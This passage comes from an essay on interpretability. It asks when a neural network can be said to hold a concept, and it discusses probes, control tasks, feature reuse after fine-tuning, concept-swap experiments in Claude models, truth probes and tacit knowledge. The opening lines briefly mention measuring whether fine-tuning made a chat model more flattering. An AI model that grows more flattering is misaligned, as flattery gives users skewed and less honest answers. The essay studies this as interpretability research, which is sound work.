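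We measure activations before the answer begins, when both checkpoints have processed the same words. The checkpoints will write different answers, so a reading taken during those answers might rise simply because the new text is more flattering.

These results would support the claim that training made the model more flattering by strengthening an existing direction. "Persona" suggests something wider, such as a group of traits that change together. If the model became more flattering but no less honest about facts and no warmer in other conversations, it would be clearer to say only that it flatters more.

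### What an experiment could settle

Several questions about a base model are factual: whether it had a direction close to one that the chat model uses for harmful requests, which texts activated that direction, whether a probe could already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and what the later layers did with the information.

Suppose we found that the direction already existed in the base model, where it was active on news reports about crimes and made words about crime more likely. Suppose also that a probe could pick out harmful requests, but the base model didn't use this information to refuse them. Fine-tuning then reused an old feature if we identify features by their direction, but the feature is new if we identify features by when they activate and how the model uses them. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the feature is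 new, because they use different criteria for what makes it the same feature.

Someone who thinks a concept is an ability would ask whether the base model could refuse harmful requests at all. This is also partly a question of fact, and the answer can depend on how we prompt the model. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples in the prompt alone made a base model behave much like a chat model. If examples also got it to refuse appropriately, fine-tuning would have made an existing ability the default.

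In some cases the choice of criterion wouldn't matter. Everyone should accept that fine-tuning added something new if the base model had no similar direction, no probe could find the information in it, and no prompt could make it produce the behaviour. Everyone should also call a feature old if it kept its direction, activation pattern and use, and only became stronger.

The studies by Minder and colleagues and by Galichin and colleagues may be compatible, though they seem to support opposite sides. Both examined Gemma 2 2B, at layers 13 and 15 in their main experiments. To test whether they are compatible, someone could check whether the vectors of the first study's chat-specific latents have close matches in a dictionary trained only on the base model's activations at layer 13. If most had a match, the two studies would largely be describing the same change, one as new features and the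 other as old features with new activation patterns. If few did, fine-tuning would have added directions that the base model's dictionary lacks, which would weaken the claim that it mostly reuses old features.

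## When a network can be said to hold a concept

Researchers who disagree about whether fine-tuning gave a model a new concept may also disagree about what it takes to have one. "The model has the concept of French" could be a weak claim about the model's activations or a strong one about its beliefs. The table lists five versions of the claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Applied to French | Evidence needed |
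|---|---|---|
| Readable | the activations carry information about whether a text is in French | a probe does much better on the real labels than on random ones |
| Used | this information affects the output | removing or swapping it changes the output as predicted, and a matched control doesn't |
| Combinable | the same internal item works together with many other concepts | one change to the item has the right effect in tasks that played no part in finding it |
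| Reportable | the model can put the concept into words when asked | changing the item changes the model's report |
| Believed | the model takes something to be true by means of the concept, such as that a letter is in French | a state responds to evidence and guides many kinds of answers and actions |

A stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, an alarm with a recorded voice can report smoke but can't combine smoke with anything else.

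### Readable but unused

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe has learned a task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. If the real task is to read each word's part of speech from its activation, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" is always a 7 and "run" is always a 2. These labels played no part in the network's training, so the probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

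Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe. The linear probe's result is therefore better evidence that the activations carry parts of speech in an accessible form.

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for use by removing a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations and measuring how much worse its predictions became. They compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on a property. Unit C in the small network with a spare copy was also readable, but the network didn't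 use it.

### Four tests based on Fodor

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick combined probes with removal to test for several requirements at once. They started from five conditions that Jerry Fodor set out in 1998: concepts act as mental causes and effects, they apply to things in the world, they are parts of thoughts and of one another, many of them are learned, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, since few people doubt that networks learn, and turned the rest into four tests.

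They tested five image models and no language models. One had already been trained on labelled photographs, two had been trained on images with captions, and two started from random weights. The experiment used images of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines.

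| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | change one property of an image, keep everything else the same, and check that the predicted name is right | passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| Same type | train a probe for layout on some classes and test it on others | passed |
| Modular | remove layout from the activation and check that probes can still read shape and outline | largely passed |
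| Causal | remove layout and check that the classifier confuses names that differ only in layout | failed by all five models |

Whether the models passed depended partly on the training data. When 99% of daxes were red during training, and every other class also had a usual colour, the pretrained models named new images correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A probe that learned layout from one class per layout was about 75% accurate on unfamiliar classes, and did better when it learned from more classes. So a probe that had only seen vertical ovals could often recognise vertical rectangles, which suggests that the models represented "vertical" in much the same way for both shapes.

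In the causal test, removing layout should have left the classifier guessing between classes that differ only in layout, such as a dax and a "slup". It still told them apart far more often than chance. When Lovering and Pavlick removed more directions, the classifier got worse at everything, including shape and outline.

Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the classifier was relying on something other than what the layout probe read. The model may have a separate representation for each combination, as the vision model in the earlier example could have one for "blegg" as well as for "blue" and "egg". It could then recognise a dax without using its representations of the parts. To see whether the representations of parts and combinations were linked, they compared layers. The parts became readable at earlier layers than the combinations, and accuracy on the combinations was often close to what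 would be expected if the model built them from the parts. For example, if probes for layout, shape and outline were right 90%, 90% and 80% of the time, the expected accuracy for the whole would be about 65%. But before the final layer, the probes and the classifier mostly made mistakes on different images. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because a probe and a classifier that are both guessing will disagree even if they rely on the same representation.

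The failure is weaker evidence against these models than it sounds. The classifier that assigned the names was itself a linear probe trained on the model's output activations, so the test showed that two probes read layout differently, not that the model's later layers don't use it. Lovering and Pavlick also warn that the removal method could be at fault, since it removes only linear information and they reported results after removing one direction.

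More recent experiments, using other tools on language models, have found the kind of causal effects this test looked for. For example, McCoy and colleagues made an edit that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer. This changed one part of a combination and had the predicted effect on the whole.

### Combining concepts

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can work out what a description refers to, as a person could with "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" even without having heard the word "moon". The researchers gave a model example descriptions with their matching words, then a new description without its word. Llama 3 70B, an open model, produced the exact word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

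To check whether the model was just copying, the researchers included the test description among the examples with a wrong label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. Scrambling the word order of the descriptions also affected its answers, so the answers depended on more than which words the descriptions contained. The model might still have memorised some definitions from its training text, although the results were similar with different descriptions of the same concept.

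Xu and colleagues also compared the activations for thousands of concepts by correlating distances, as Laakso and Cottrell did with their small networks. The pattern of similarities after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and the pattern after 24 examples correlated with it at 0.97. The similarities also correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors.

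These results support the claims that relations between concepts can be read from the activations and that the model can identify a concept from a description. They are weaker evidence that the model uses those relations. Across 67 models, those whose concept similarities were closer to Llama 3 70B's did better on a range of language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. But larger models with more training data tended to resemble Llama 3 70B more closely, and they would probably do better on most tasks anyway. To show that a model uses the relations, researchers would have to change them and see whether its answers change.

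Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made changes of this kind, to single concepts, in several Claude models. They first calculated a vector for every token in the vocabulary, at each layer. To do this, they measured how a small change to an activation would change the model's final activations, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

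*J* = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

vector for "spider" = (output weights for "spider") × *J*

Adding this vector to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Averaging over prompts matters because a vector from a single prompt could reflect something peculiar to that prompt.

They then used these vectors to swap concepts. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 0.5, 7). The swap exchanges the activation's first two numbers and leaves the third unchanged, giving (0.5, 3, 7). Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After the swap it answered 6, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt. In 50 prompts that needed an unstated step like this, swaps made the new answer the model's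 first choice 70% of the time.

The spider vector might have changed the answer only because it contained some of the vector for "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the animal before it computes the number of legs.

This is evidence of use. To test for combination, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in different tasks. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers for the capital, the language and the continent, as it should if all three depend on one representation of the country. They repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The model's first choice became the right answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap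 worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model might do arithmetic without these vectors, or its representation of "seven" might not line up with the vector for the word.

The swaps show that one concept can work with several operations, but they don't show how a model joins concepts into a thought. The researchers point out that their method finds a list of active concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how they are connected. McCoy and colleagues' edits are better evidence about that kind of structure. Neither result shows that a model can combine every concept with every other, which the strongest version of Evans's Generality Constraint requires.

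### Reporting a concept

A model can output "French" because it has learned that this word often follows "The letter was written in". For its answer to count as a report of an internal state, changing the state should change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Claude answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the vectors for soccer and rugby, it answered "Rugby".

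This result is partly built into the method, since the researchers chose these vectors for their effect on the model's output. Comparing them with other ways of representing the same concept is more informative. The researchers split the average activation for prompts about a concept into a part made up of a few of their vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. So most of what a probe could detect about a concept may have little to do with whether the model can report it.

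The researchers also separated report from other uses. They gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the vectors for Spanish and French while it read the question. These are the results for one of the eight passages:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
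| say whether a French sentence interrupts it | yes | yes |

"Spanish" was about equally readable in all four tasks, but the swap affected only the first two. To continue in Spanish, the model must have used information about the language that the swap didn't change. If you had tested only the continuation, you would have concluded that the "Spanish" vector was readable but unused, and if you had tested only the question about the author, you would have concluded that the model used it. Each conclusion is correct for the task tested but not for all four, so a claim about use should say which tasks it covers.

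A network can also use information before it is able to report it. While Claude was tracking line length so that it could break lines at a fixed width, no number vectors were prominent, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with the vectors for numbers in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When the researchers instead asked Claude for the length, number vectors appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

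Gurnee and colleagues go further and claim that the reportable concepts form a "global workspace", like the one that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. They are less sure that these form one system, because separate mechanisms could make different concepts available. They also note that the method has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for a concept whose name takes several tokens, as "sheepdog" may. The model's concepts may therefore not correspond one-to-one with its vocabulary.

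Being able to report a concept is also different from being able to report how one used it. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little in common with the method it had used.

### Believing something

A model could have a reportable concept of French without having a belief about whether a particular letter is in French. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised two methods of training probes for truth, partly because the probes failed on negated statements. They also raised a problem that would remain even if the probes handled negation.

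One of the methods doesn't tell the probe which statements are true. It gives the probe pairs of opposite statements, *S* and not-*S*, and trains it to assign each one a score *p* between 0 and 1. Training minimises

(*p*(*S*) + *p*(not-*S*) − 1)² + min(*p*(*S*), *p*(not-*S*))²

The first term is zero if the two scores add up to 1, as probabilities should. The second penalises uncertain scores, so a probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The statement "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false but widely believed. A probe for truth would give it 0 and its negation 1, while a probe for popular opinion would do the reverse. Both have a loss of zero, so training does not favour the probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that the same is true of probes for many other properties.

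Labels help only if the statements include cases where truth differs from the other properties the probe might be tracking, such as popular opinion, and no one can list all of those properties. A convincing probe for belief would therefore also need evidence from interventions. If moving a statement's representation along the "truth" direction changed the model's answers, its plans and the conclusions it drew, popular opinion would be a less likely explanation, though the model might still be going along with the statement without believing it. Levinstein and Herrmann didn't conclude that models have no beliefs. Beckmann and Queloz cite their work for the point that we can learn little from a model's training objective about how the model meets it.

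In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) defends a weaker claim, that language models can have tacit knowledge. She takes the idea from the philosopher Martin Davies, who placed it between explicit knowledge, such as a stored rule that a system looks up, and mere conformity, where a system's answers happen to fit a rule. On his account, a system has tacit knowledge if related answers have a common cause inside it. For example, a network might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" with "Paris" because both prompts engage the same component. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers without a shared component.

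Interventions can distinguish a network whose answers about where the Eiffel Tower is share a common cause from one that has memorised each answer separately. Changing the common cause should change all of those answers but not the answers about where the Brandenburg Gate is, whereas changing one memorised answer should affect only that answer.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations couldn't meet his conditions. He required similar inputs to share an identical property that makes the system process them in the same way, but a network's activation for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations only need to be close enough for the network to process them in the same way.

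Her main evidence is Meng and colleagues' editing experiments, in which changing one fact usually changed the answers to rephrased prompts and left most other facts alone. She reports that after an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model also described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. This is modest evidence that the edit changed more than a memorised answer, since it also affected an inference.

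However, an edit can create a common cause instead of finding one. Hase and colleagues found that edits also work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact, which Budding accepts as a reason for caution. Suppose the original model had a separate mechanism for each of ten ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. An edit that wrote "Berlin" strongly enough at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" could override all ten, and the results would look the same as if there had been a common cause. A better test would be to use five of the prompts to find a component, remove its normal contribution, and check whether the model also loses the answer to the other five. Removal adds no new answer, so if all ten failed together and the model still recalled facts about other landmarks, it probably had a common cause before any edit.

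Even then, the network might not have a belief. Budding explains that philosophers have doubted whether tacit knowledge is knowledge. A speaker can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it. They may also use what they tacitly know only to form sentences, whereas a belief can guide almost anything they do. Budding sets this debate aside. If the sceptics are right, finding that a network's answers about the Eiffel Tower share a common cause is evidence that it uses some information systematically, but not that it has the concept of a tower or believes anything about one.

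### Is a feature enough?

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz defend one of the most generous answers. They hold that understanding means grasping connections, and that a model has "conceptual understanding" when a feature connects the different ways something can appear. Their examples include a feature for transport infrastructure that is active for trains, ferries and wormholes, and a feature for eyes that is active on the colon in a typed smiley face.

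They hold that a feature can be compared with human concepts, at least on some theories, only if it is both readable and used, in the table's terms, and also meets the old requirement that it can be applied correctly or incorrectly. They treat knowledge of facts as a separate, higher kind of understanding, so a model could have a concept of Michael Jordan before it connects him with basketball.

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk abstract from January 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, starts from behaviour instead. It recommends the methods scientists have developed to study the minds of animals, infants and people with brain injuries. It also claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns point to aspects of human thought that may be essential to what we mean by "concept".

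Both sides could accept that models have readable features and use them. They seem to disagree about whether that is enough to hold a concept, or whether the concept must also be combinable, so that a model which can use it in one task can use it in others that people would find no harder. The abstract doesn't specify which aspects of human thought are missing, so this is only the most natural reading. Beckmann and Queloz can explain uneven performance because they expect features to exist alongside memorised answers and crude shortcuts. For them, a model that fails a task may have the concept but not be using it there.

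Researchers could test that explanation by collecting 200 varied tasks that involve French and finding the ones a model fails. For each task, they could check whether the French feature was active and whether replacing it with another language's feature changed the answer. If replacing it rarely mattered in the failed tasks but usually mattered in the successful ones, the model would have a feature that works well but that it often bypasses, as Beckmann and Queloz suggest. If the model used the feature and still failed, the feature would support less than a person's concept of French does, and it would be harder to say that having the feature amounts to having the concept.
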